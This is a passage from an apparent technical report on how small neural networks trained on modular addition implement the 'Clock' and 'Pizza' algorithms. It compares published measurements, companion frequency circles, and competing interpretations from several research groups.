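Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, but reverses when the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. The network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17 (calculated here). ReLU neurons can easily produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In one attention-free Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 hidden neurons did this for the largest circle.

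The two methods give different logits, the network's scores for each candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance from the centre to the midpoint between a and b. It is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

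With a prime modulus, no two tokens are exactly opposite on a circle, so the factor is never zero and the exact formula always ranks the correct answer first. But for p = 59 the factor can be as small as 0.027, and then small errors in the other layers can change the answer. The factor is this small at different values of a−b for each of Model A's main circles (worked out here).

| Frequency | Differences a−b at which the tokens are almost opposite |
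|---|---|
| 17 | 26 and 33 |
| 3 | 10 and 49 |
| 44 | 2 and 57 |

With three equally weighted circles, the correct answer's logit never falls below 30% of its maximum, compared with 2.7% for a single circle. Using several circles therefore raises the correct answer's lowest logit in a Pizza network. It also widens the margin between right and wrong answers, as it does in a Clock network.

### Telling the methods apart

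We can tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart by setting c = a + b and checking whether the logit varies with a−b. The Clock formula gives 1 for every pair, while the Pizza formula gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

Zhong and colleagues use "distance irrelevance" to measure how much the correct answer's logit depends on a−b. They compute the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same a−b, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a−b explains almost all the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

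They also compared the formulas with all 59 × 59 × 59 of Model A's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would, by our calculation, explain about 80% of the variance even in an ideal Pizza network. The 75% is therefore not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock.

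Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a logit responds to the same small change in the embedding of a or of b. Pizza should score near 1. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33. This measure is less informative about the method, because any network that receives only the sum of the two embeddings must score exactly 1, whatever it does with the sum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use it to rule out the Clock and use distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza.

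Model B's results did not perfectly match the Clock either. After circle isolation, its logits varied with a+b, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model added the angles correctly but that the final step worked imperfectly with only one circle.

The method can't be identified from the plot and the architecture alone. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks with little attention mostly used the Pizza and those with more mostly used the Clock, but wider networks needed stronger attention before the Clock became more common. After several attempts at width 1,024, they obtained a network with full attention, circular embeddings and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza.

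The method can also change during training. In a network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in the logits and gradually faded. Plots of the embeddings over training could therefore show a circle growing steadily while the later layers change how they use it.

### Circles that are visible but hardly used

Each of Model A's main circles has a companion at twice its frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency brings together tokens on opposite sides of a circle. For example, tokens 0 and 26 are at places 0 and 29 on the circle of frequency 17, almost half a turn apart. On the circle of frequency 34, they are at places 0 and 58, which are neighbours.

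Nevertheless, the three companions reached only 16.7% accuracy without the main circles. Their formula explains why they do badly alone. Each contributes

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)),

where w belongs to the main circle. If a and b are opposite on the main circle, the first cosine is −1 and the companion supports the correct answer. If a = b, it is 1 and the companion counts against the correct answer. Even a perfect companion would therefore rank the correct answer first for only 30 of the 59 differences (worked out here). Low accuracy alone does not prove that a circle contributes nothing, so it is also necessary to remove the circle and see what the network loses.

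Zhong and colleagues report two accuracies for Model A's three main circles, 91.4% in the main text and 99.7% in a footnote, without explaining the difference. An appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after removing the companion circles, which suggests an explanation. If they removed only those circles, the smaller components remained in the embeddings, whereas keeping only the first six components removes the smaller ones too. The table is based on this interpretation.

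| What remains in Model A's embeddings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three main circles and three companions | 100% |
| Everything except the companions | 99.7% |
| Three main circles | 91.4% |
| Largest circle | 32.8% |
| Companions without the main circles | 16.7% |

On this reading, the companions and the smaller components can largely substitute for each other. With the smaller components present, the network gets about 10 fewer of the 3,481 pairs right when the companions are removed. Without the smaller components, it gets about 300 fewer right. A circle's importance therefore depends on what else the network can use, which the circle's share of the variance does not measure.

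Companions may matter more early in training. At epoch 600 in another constant-attention network, removing a companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to correct the main circles' weak spots and that weight decay later makes the network rely on them less, though they remain visible in the embeddings.

The little-used sixth frequency in the p = 113 network may be another such case. Fuentes and colleagues identify it as 31 and find that its effect on the output at that frequency is much weaker than those of the five main frequencies. Frequency 31 gives the same circle as 82, which is twice 41, one of the five, so it could be a companion. But the match could be a coincidence, since a frequency picked at random from the other 51 has about a 10% chance of being double one of the five (calculated here).

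### Are Clock and Pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute the distinction, based on PCA of first-layer neurons grouped by frequency. The networks they examined included trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two components accounted for nearly all of a group's variance, and the pairs (a, b) formed a disc.

They explain the disc with what they call a simple neuron, whose input is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b:

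cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ = ψ in every neuron of the group, all the inputs are combinations of two patterns, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the group carries the same information as the Pizza's first step. A Clock would instead put all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a ring. Groups of simple neurons cannot produce that ring, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally.

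If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group needs four patterns, which is why the network that receives the two embeddings side by side has four equal components. The pairs then lie on a torus, because each position combines a point on one circle with a point on another. An embedding circle can therefore lead to a disc or a torus in the next layer.

There is strong evidence that Models A and B start in much the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair activated each neuron most. With both constant and standard attention, these pairs were concentrated around a = b, as φ = ψ predicts. By the statistical measure they used, constant-attention networks differed from standard-attention networks only a tenth to a fifth as much as standard-attention networks differed from those with side-by-side embeddings.

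The claim that the Clock does not occur is less secure. The theorem covers only the inputs to the first layer and assumes simple neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found that some neurons in the standard-attention networks also contain a wave in a+b, which requires some multiplication before that layer. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' tests on many networks, neither test always separated the two types, but the two types differed greatly in average gradient symmetricity.

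In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that both types of network have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in a+b in later layers and in the logits. If they are right, "Pizza" and "Clock" describe successive stages of one method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* makes a similar but more general argument that each frequency favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining several frequencies leaves only one answer. In Model A, the neurons of frequency 15 (the same circle as 44) favour answers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart. The Clock network's neurons divide up the answers in the same way.

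Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Two networks can share a first stage and a general strategy and still differ in how their logits depend on a−b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence, and the first-layer disc does not explain why it is so much weaker in Model B. One possible reason is the neurons that already contain a wave in a+b. Removing that wave while keeping the rest of their input would test this explanation.

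### How far the standard network is from ideal rotation

Fuentes and colleagues examined what happens in the p = 113 network between the tokens' positions on a circle. In an ideal Clock, when b is fixed and a moves around a small loop, the output traces a rotated and perhaps rescaled copy of that loop, so a circular loop stays circular.

To test this, they replaced the embeddings with their components at one frequency, moved them continuously through the plane, and measured the neuron layer's contribution to the output at the same frequency. They measured the distortion of this map by the size of its Beltrami coefficient, which is 0 if small circles stay circular and 1 if they collapse to a line. Above 1, the map reverses orientation, so a clockwise loop becomes anticlockwise.

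| Frequency | Median distortion | Median axis ratio of the resulting ellipse | Share of positions with reversed orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.45 | 2.6 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 4.1% |

Small circles typically become ellipses about twice as long as they are wide, although the network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly and its embedding circles are round to within 3%. A nearly perfect ring in the embeddings is therefore not evidence that the next layers rotate it without distortion.

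An ideal Pizza would distort small circles by almost this amount. It keeps the midpoint's distance from the centre and doubles its angle, so it stretches a small step around the centre twice as much as a small step outward. The axis ratio is therefore 2 and the distortion is 1/3 everywhere (worked out here). At frequency 14, the orientation reverses only where the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite, and there the Pizza's midpoint has no clear direction.

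This similarity supports the view that a network with standard attention begins with a Pizza-like step, but does not prove it, because other maps can also produce an axis ratio near 2 and Fuentes and colleagues did not compare their measurements with a Pizza. Comparing the direction of stretching at each position would be a stricter test, because an ideal Pizza always stretches at right angles to the line from the centre to the midpoint.

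Distortion can be low well before the network has finished learning to add. Median distortion across the five frequencies fell from 0.94 at the start of training to 0.39 by epoch 1,400, about its final value. At epoch 2,400, these frequencies still accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in the logits, compared with 97% at epoch 40,000. Distortion also hardly predicts how far the correct answer leads the others. At epoch 9,400, the correlation between the two across 8,939 test pairs was at most 0.026 in absolute value at every frequency.

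Fuentes and colleagues repeated the measurement in six more runs, taking the five strongest embedding frequencies from each. Of the 30 circles, 25 had a median distortion below 0.5 and five had one of 0.7 or more. In this report's comparison of the published values, four of those five have exactly twice the frequency of another strong circle in the same run, such as 18 in a run that also has 9. Only two of the other 25 do.

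Companion circles could explain this pattern, because a companion affects the output at its main circle's frequency, not its own. Measuring a companion's output at its own frequency would then mostly capture irrelevant activity, even if the network uses the circle. Fuentes and colleagues' method could test this by measuring the output of each doubled circle at half its frequency.
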